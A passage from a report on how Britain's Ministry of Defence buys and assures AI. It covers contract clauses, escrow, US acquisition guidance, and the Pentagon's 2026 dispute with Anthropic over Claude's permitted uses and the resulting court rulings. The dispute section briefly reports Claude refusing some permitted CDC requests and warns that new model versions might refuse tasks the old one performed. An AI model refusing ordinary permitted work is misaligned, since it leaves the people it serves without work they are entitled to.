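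Their main proposal was a "system card", which the supplier and the customer would ideally fill in together. It covers more than a model card does, including the system's mission and legal basis, the organisations in its supply chain, the contract's transparency terms and the plan for updates. The people who assess the card should be different from those who fill it in.

A supplier that is free to refuse can leave much of the card blank. One lawyer in law enforcement told the researchers that "contract is king", and they suggested several clauses:

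- The customer, or an outside party, can carry out audits and spot checks, with protected arrangements for examining the supplier's secrets.
- The supplier provides evidence of where its data came from.
- The supplier reports and fixes faults.
- Someone preserves a snapshot of the system when it causes harm.

Investigators need the snapshot because products change often. If the detector marks a school bus as a military truck on Monday and the supplier updates it on Tuesday, they need Monday's version. Powell and Oswald also wanted suppliers to disclose other customers who might raise security concerns. They suggested clauses from the city of Amsterdam and the EU as models, which lawyers would have to adapt to English law.

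The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners thought they lacked. They don't show that the framework works, since the researchers applied it only to hypothetical cases and recommended trying it on real systems.

Part of what Powell and Oswald wanted now exists in defence. CSIS reports that teams across defence use the DAIC's model card template. But the DAIC doesn't seem to have credited the Turing study publicly, and it chose the model card, which Powell and Oswald had hoped to replace with something broader. Standard contract clauses have not followed, and Cooke was still recommending that the Ministry write some more than two years after Powell and Oswald called for them. The intelligence agencies may have their own clauses and keep them private.

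### A similar gap in American guidance

Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* They took two imaginary programmes through the planning stage. One used AI to combine images, radar and intercepted signals, and recommended targets to a human operator. The other, conventional software for planning fuel-efficient flights, helped them separate problems specific to AI from general weaknesses in the pathway. They rated the guidance on each of five subjects as explicit, partial or absent.

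| Subject | Guidance for the targeting programme | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if the team also finds the separate guidance on testing AI |
| Data and data rights | Partial | Minimum standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Cyber security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, weights and software |
| Upkeep | Partial | Thresholds for detecting drift and for retraining |
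| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review to check that it works |

The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, but its gaps matter more for the targeting system. If that system made a wrong recommendation, for example, its team might be unable to tell whether the cause was a hacked program, poisoned data or a bad component from another company. Lugo and Davis argue that when guidance omits such requirements, officials who don't already know what to ask for tend to accept whatever the contractor proposes.

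One author with experience of defence purchasing did all the rating, and another expert might have drawn the line between "explicit" and "partial" differently. The study covers written guidance rather than real contracts, so it can show what a team would have to work out for itself, but not how often teams fail to do so.

A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office provides one useful model. It recommends that agencies control their own test data and set performance standards that each new version must meet before deployment. British contracts could include both terms at little cost to the supplier.

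### Cooke's proposed clauses

Cooke's CSIS brief proposes standard clauses for five kinds of asset: training data, model weights, evaluation data, operational data and configuration files. The Ministry's rights to each would depend on what the mission needs. Contracts above some threshold would also include clauses to protect the Ministry if a supplier fails, leaves the market or refuses to cooperate.

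The supplier would deposit its training data, weights and configuration files with a neutral third party, an arrangement called escrow. If the truck detector's maker went bankrupt, the Ministry could recover the files and hire another firm to maintain the detector. This works only if the deposit is complete and up to date. To check, someone should occasionally rebuild the detector from the deposited files and see whether it marks a set of known pictures the same way as the version in service.

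Contracts would also name a possible successor and let the Ministry step in to keep the service running. The supplier would have to give a minimum notice period before withdrawing or materially changing the service. It would have to supply the tools and documents needed to run the model elsewhere.

Another clause would require suppliers to disclose what their product depends on, both when they win the contract and whenever this changes materially. This would include other companies' components, the countries where the computing takes place, and any foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that the supplier adapted. The disclosure would help testers as well as security staff. For example, if a unit uses one company's detector to check another's, and both companies adapted the same public model, the two detectors may miss the same trucks, making the second a weaker check than it appears.

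Finally, Cooke wants contracts to ringfence money for monitoring, evaluation, retraining and updates, and to set agreed triggers for retraining. In the earlier example, the unit had to confirm about 63 cases a week to notice a five-point fall in accuracy within a month. At an hour per case, that is nearly two full-time jobs. A unit with no budget for this work would probably stop doing it, and no problems would be visible at first.

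### The cost to small firms

These clauses would cost small firms proportionately more. If escrow, disclosure and extra documents cost a supplier £40,000 per contract, that would be 0.4% of a £10 million contract but 20% of a £200,000 one.

Small companies may worry more about intellectual property than paperwork. A small company's value may lie mostly in one model and the data behind it. If the Ministry could pass these to a competitor, the company might raise its price or decline to bid. CSIS notes that the Ministry's ten largest suppliers already receive 39% of its procurement budget, while much of Britain's AI talent works in smaller firms. Clauses that drove those firms away could leave the Ministry with worse models, even if it had excellent access to them.

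Cooke wants the Ministry to review how its present rules on suppliers' existing intellectual property can disadvantage small firms. Narrower rights for the Ministry would solve much of this problem. The supplier could keep ownership and let the Ministry test the model, with testers bound to secrecy. An escrow agent would hold the weights and release them to the Ministry only if the supplier failed or broke the contract. The Ministry could pay the escrow fee.

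A threshold would also exempt the smallest contracts, but Cooke doesn't specify what it should be based on. If it were based on price, a £150,000 tool that proposes targets might be exempt from the clauses while a £5 million personnel system would have to include them. The risk rating under JSP 936 would be a better basis, although a team that overestimated its controls could then avoid both the clauses and outside approval.

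### Three months to buy and longer to test

In April 2026 the Ministry opened a buying route with a three-month target for certain products. Contracts above £20 million had previously taken 6.5 years on average, though the two figures are not directly comparable because those large contracts presumably include ships and vehicles. Faster buying is still valuable for AI, because a detector specified six years before delivery might be designed for cameras that the unit no longer flies.

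Three months is enough to test the truck detector if the team already has suitable pictures. At two test runs a day, the uncrewed vehicle could complete about 180 runs in that time, enough to show a failure rate below about 1.6% if none failed. In practice it would complete fewer, because inviting and comparing bids takes up part of the three months.

The Ministry can sign quickly without cutting tests short if the contract separates buying a system from using it. The first stage could cover access and testing, with later payments and deployment depending on the results. Cooke similarly proposes that each stage of a fast-route contract should produce evidence in proportion to the system's risk rating. The contract should set the pass mark from the start, because a unit that has spent months preparing for a new tool will be tempted to accept a lower mark.

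Short deadlines also make standard clauses more useful. A team with three months to choose a supplier can't easily negotiate separate terms for weights and logs with every bidder, and might leave them out to save time.

### Replacing one model with another

According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), a £3.1 million contract that the government announced on 2 December 2026 should let the forces swap AI models from many suppliers without replacing the systems underneath. The British company Arondite will extend Cobalt, its software for coordinating missions, which the Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use. The project, Sovereign Harness, is one of the first two winners in a £180 million scheme that lets companies keep the intellectual property they create.

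If the forces can easily swap models, suppliers have less power to raise prices or dictate terms. The forces could become dependent on Arondite instead, so the contract for the harness also needs exit terms. The announcement does not say who would test a model before a swap.

A new model needs its own tests even if it connects perfectly and makes fewer errors. In the earlier example, analysts who reviewed only the least confident outputs left 26 of the system's 50 errors uncaught. Suppose a new model makes only 30 errors but gives most of them high confidence scores, so only five come up for review. If the analysts again catch 60% of the errors they see, they catch three, leaving 27 uncaught, one more than with the old model.

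The team should test the new model with the unit's review rules, settings and hardware, and restart its monitoring from a new baseline. If the Ministry owns a good set of verification pictures, the team could do much of this in days. The harness could also make it easier to run a new model in the background while the unit still relies on the old one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon had to quickly replace Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, after a dispute with the company over permitted uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit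 "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it refused. That day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from military systems.

The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael also wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and weights. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Michael thought this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. The America First Policy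 Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company may decline military business but can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic argued that it based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. It believed that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and told it before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

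The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Anthropic also could not see what users asked the model or enforce the two limits technically. Each new version replaced the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested it before use. On 27 August 2026 the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set aside the designation that Hegseth had made under an older procurement law.

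A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, when it voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of its models through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber". The majority considered the company's motives irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

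Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to a rehearing.

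The two courts' technical findings are compatible, because a deployed copy stays as the buyer tested it, but a buyer who wants improvements has to accept whatever the supplier trains next. The next version might refuse tasks the old one performed. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Testers can find such refusals by giving each new version a sample of the unit's real work.

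Testing could also inform part of the argument over permitted uses. A buyer can measure how reliable a model is at a task, although the buyer and supplier may still disagree about how reliable it needs to be. Whether a supplier should allow surveillance isn't something a test can determine, so the parties have to settle it in the contract, preferably before the forces come to rely on the model.

*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the technology trade body techUK, used the dispute to argue that a buyer who can't evaluate a system depends on its vendor. That is a sound warning for Britain. The article also claimed that the American military had no independent way to evaluate Claude, but the California court's findings contradict this, and the Pentagon depended on the model even though it could test it.

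The Pentagon gave its organisations 180 days to remove Claude. If a British unit had the same deadline and needed three months to buy a replacement and four to test it, it would have no approved model for about a month. A unit that can't work without a model should therefore buy and test a second one in advance.
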